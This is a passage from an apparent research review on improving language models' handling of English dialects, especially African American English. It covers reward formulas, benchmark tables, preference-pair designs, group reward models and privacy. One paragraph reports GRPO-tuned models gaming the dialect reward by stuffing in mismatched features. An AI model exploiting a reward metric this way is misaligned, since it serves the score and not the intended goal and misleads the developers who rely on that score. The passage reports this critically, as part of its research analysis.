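- **GSPO** works similarly, but adjusts the probability of a whole answer at once, while GRPO works token by token.

The reward for GRPO and GSPO was

*R* = 0.8 · *D* + 0.1 · *M*₁ + 0.1 · *M*₂, with *D* = log(1 + Σ *p*ᵢ).

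Here *p*ᵢ is a classifier's estimated probability that the answer contains dialect feature *i*. *M*₁ and *M*₂ measure how close the answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Dialect features therefore had four times as much weight as meaning.

The next table shows scores for the broad route on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tests, and on the same tests converted into AAE. AAE was not one of the three target varieties, so each model's second row shows whether the training helped with dialect in general.

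| Model and test | Original model | Continued pretraining | Instruction tuning | DPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SAE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| Qwen, AAE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 66.0 |
| Llama, SAE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Llama, AAE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 43.7 | 42.8 |
| Gemma, SAE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 |
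| Gemma, AAE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 45.5 | 43.4 |

Continued pretraining lowered every score in the table, and no model regained its original score in SAE. Qwen ended up much better in AAE, Llama about the same and Gemma worse. Gemma had already gone through instruction tuning before the experiment, so it may have had more ability to lose. Such losses may be avoidable. In earlier work cited by the paper, continued pretraining narrowed the gap for Québec French with little loss on other tests.

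The preference methods changed these scores by less than 2 points compared with instruction tuning. Their effects on some other tests were larger but inconsistent. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, DPO raised Qwen's score from 53.7 to 74.2, while GRPO lowered Llama's from 45.6 to 30.7. In the targeted route for Australian English, DPO lowered Qwen's score on the AAE tests from 55.9 to 50.0 and raised Llama's from 45.4 to 47.1.

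The models' replies changed more visibly. For each variety, two people familiar with it compared how the Llama models answered 25 casual questions. Leaving out ties, they judged the targeted instruction-tuned model more dialectal than the ordinary one in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. Adding GRPO brought no clear improvement. When they compared the three preference methods, DPO did best for Indian and Northern British English, and GSPO did best for Australian English.

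GRPO performed poorly in these comparisons, although its answers scored highest for dialect features. The feature list came from an atlas that records which constructions exist in each variety, but not how often or where speakers use them. A model can therefore earn reward by packing in features that sound wrong together. For example, one Northern British answer from a GRPO-tuned Qwen model combined a dialect pronoun with corporate language when it described decisions that "align with me core values".

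The researchers call the main result a robustness–generation gap. Continued pretraining and instruction tuning largely determined how well the models handled dialect input, while preference tuning changed how they wrote. But the reward never measured whether the model had answered a dialect request correctly, so the experiment doesn't show that preference tuning can't improve comprehension. A test of that would pair dialect requests with right and wrong answers. The evaluation also compared replies only by how dialectal they were, not by which one speakers would want.

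### Preference pairs that match the user

If every preference pair favors dialect, a model may learn to use dialect with everyone. Kou and colleagues found this when they added pairs whose preferred reply was in AAE or Singlish to the DPO data for OLMo 2 1B. Adding 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on dialect features that the pairs didn't contain. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, the model mirrored users slightly more, but it also used dialect features in replies to people who wrote in SAE.

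They then designed three kinds of pairs to teach the model when to hold back:

| User's request | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Share of these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | About as much dialect as the user | SAE | 50% |
| Dialect | About as much dialect as the user | Dialect features in every sentence | 25% |
| SAE | SAE | Dialect features in every sentence | 25% |

These calibrated pairs raised the mirroring score by 0.17 for features left out of training. One-sided pairs built with the same tools raised it by 0.20, but they also added 0.38 dialect features per 100 words to replies to SAE users and gave Singlish replies about ten times as many dialect features per word as the user's own writing. The calibrated pairs had almost no effect on replies to SAE users and did not reduce the model's ability to follow instructions.

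The preference comparison itself seems to have mattered here. When Kou and colleagues used the matching replies for instruction tuning instead, mirroring didn't increase, although they ran that version only once.

The method still failed three of the five criteria set in advance. Replies to AAE users contained only 17% as many of the trained features as the users' own writing, and the amount of dialect in replies hardly changed when the amount in the user's writing did. When a user explicitly asked for standard English, the replies still contained 0.68 dialect features per 100 words. On the larger Qwen3 8B, mirroring rose by only 0.017, just short of the 0.02 target.

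Dialect requests make up less than 1% of OLMo 2 7B's usual preference data, so devoting a third of the data to them is a large commitment. A program inserted the dialect features, and AAE speakers might reject the resulting replies, in which case mirroring their dialect more closely would make the product worse.

### Preference data written by speakers

Mire and colleagues suggest that researchers collect paired SAE and AAE texts from AAE speakers, formatted as preference data. They propose this mainly for testing reward models, but developers could also train on such data. No one appears to have published an experiment that tuned a chatbot on AAE preference data written by AAE speakers, so it is unknown how much this would help.

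Data from speakers of African American English (AAE) should help models understand the dialect. Human-written AAE lowers models' accuracy more than rule-based AAE does, so training on rule-converted text prepares a model for an easier task than the one it will face. Machine-translated pairs, such as those Barnhart and colleagues used, also contain no judgments from people who know the dialect. Speakers could supply AAE requests with right and wrong answers, which would address a reward model's ranking errors.

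Such data would do less to reduce prejudice unless some of the pairs involved judgments about people. It also wouldn't settle which dialect a model should reply in, because AAE speakers disagree about that. Hiring more AAE speakers as general raters doesn't solve the problem either, because pooling their ratings with those of other raters can override their judgments.

These remedies mainly require labor from speakers. The AAE speakers who created ReDial rewrote about 94 problems each. At that rate, producing the 60,000 pairs in Kou and colleagues' experiment would take about 640 people. The number could be lower, because judging existing answers is quicker than writing new ones, and improving comprehension may need far fewer pairs than changing style. AAE has tens of millions of speakers, so finding enough people is mainly a question of money, but a language with a few thousand speakers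 may not have enough people with the time and interest.

Linguists' knowledge can replace some of this labor. Oh and colleagues used it to guide the generation of about 400,000 dialogues in nine varieties of English, though not AAE. But a linguist's list of acceptable features can't show whether the model misunderstood a request.

### Separate and personal reward models

Developers could also stop averaging different groups' preferences and train a reward model for each group. One way is to split the score for a request *x* and an answer *y* into two parts:

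*r*ᵍ(*x*, *y*) = *r*₀(*x*, *y*) + *d*ᵍ(*x*, *y*).

The shared part, *r*₀, would cover what everyone wants, such as a correct answer, and the correction, *d*ᵍ, would cover what group *g* prefers, such as a certain style. AAE speakers' knowledge of what "She BIN married" means belongs in the shared part, because the right interpretation is the same for every reader. Training completely separate models would waste that knowledge and leave the smaller group with less training data.

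The case for using group reward models for dialect still rests on reasoning rather than experiments. A group reward model would stop other users from outvoting AAE speakers. But if most AAE speakers preferred SAE replies to ordinary requests, strong tuning could still remove the AAE replies that the rest want.

A personal reward model would avoid this by learning from each user's choices, but that takes time. To be reasonably sure that someone who chooses AAE replies 70% of the time prefers them, a developer would need about 25 comparisons from that person. The person may also want different styles for work and casual conversation, so each setting would need its own comparisons. A saved preference gives the same information immediately and lets the user change it.

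Group models also require someone to decide who belongs to which group. Inferring this from dialect would carry the same risks of error and profiling as automatic mirroring. The averages could also become stereotypes. If raters from one group preferred simpler explanations, the model might give everyone in that group less detail. Asking users what they want, instead of which group they belong to, would avoid most of these problems.

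### Privacy and control of data

Models that understand AAE better could make surveillance easier. Mire and colleagues warn that better comprehension could increase privacy risks for people who are already vulnerable, and *DiaLLM* notes that someone could misuse dialect-sensitive models to infer where people come from or which group they belong to. A police force, for example, could use a model that understands AAE to monitor far more conversations than officers could read.

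Leaving models as they are would not remove the risk of profiling. Yang trained simple classifiers to identify a question's dialect from the internal activity of nine models, and every classifier was at least 99% accurate. Models can therefore already distinguish AAE from SAE well enough for profiling, while AAE speakers still get less accurate answers. Better comprehension would mainly add the ability to interpret what people say. Speakers who value privacy more than accuracy could reasonably object to that, but those who need medical or legal information have good reason to want it.

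Access to dialect data also depends on who controls it. The *DiaLLM* researchers wanted more language varieties for their pretraining data, but some of the teams that hold the recordings did not reply to their requests. Those teams controlled access, and they may or may not represent the speakers. The tweets used in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* come from a collection licensed for non-commercial academic work. That license restricts how companies can use the tweets, but it doesn't by itself give the people who wrote them a say.

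Speakers might agree to one use and oppose another. Someone could contribute AAE questions to help chatbots understand the dialect better, then find that a company has used the same data to make an advertising character speak AAE. Mire and colleagues argue that developers should give AAE speakers decision-making power over how models use their dialect. This could mean paying contributors, letting a community board approve each use, and refusing to release data for imitation.

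Developers and researchers have reasons to resist some of these limits. Public data lets outsiders check results and lets small teams build on them, and a board that must approve every use would slow both. It is also unclear who could speak for tens of millions of people. The three AAE speakers who checked data for *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* came from the West Coast and the Northeast or Mid-Atlantic, and the researchers say they still need speakers from the South. But consent is much easier to respect before training than afterward, because it is difficult to remove the influence of particular examples from a finished model.

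| Remedy | Target | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting input to SAE | Comprehension | Significant gaps remained, according to Lin and colleagues | Conversion errors and loss of the original dialect |
| Instructions about dialect and teaching | Comprehension | GPT-4's gap fell from 10.7 to 4.8 points in Zhou and colleagues' tests | Some versions need information about race |
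| Debiasing instructions | Prejudice | Less bias in side-by-side ratings in Kondapally and colleagues' tests | Results vary with the wording and the run |
| Training for equal ratings | Prejudice | Improvement on half of the traits for single texts, and on 4 of 12 side by side, in Kondapally and colleagues' tests | Treats the SAE rating as correct |
| Activation steering | Style, and consistent labels | AAE continuations chosen 18 to 24 points more often in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Needs access to the model's internal activity |
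| Dialect at every training stage | Comprehension and style | More dialectal replies in two of three varieties in *DiaLLM* | Lower general ability, and a model for each variety |
| Calibrated preference pairs | Style | More mirroring without dialect for SAE users in Kou and colleagues' small model | A third of the preference data, and weak results in a larger model |
| Preference data written by speakers | Reward scores and comprehension | No direct test for AAE | Much labor from few people |
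| Group or personal reward models | Reward scores and style | No direct test for dialect | Profiling, and averaging within groups |
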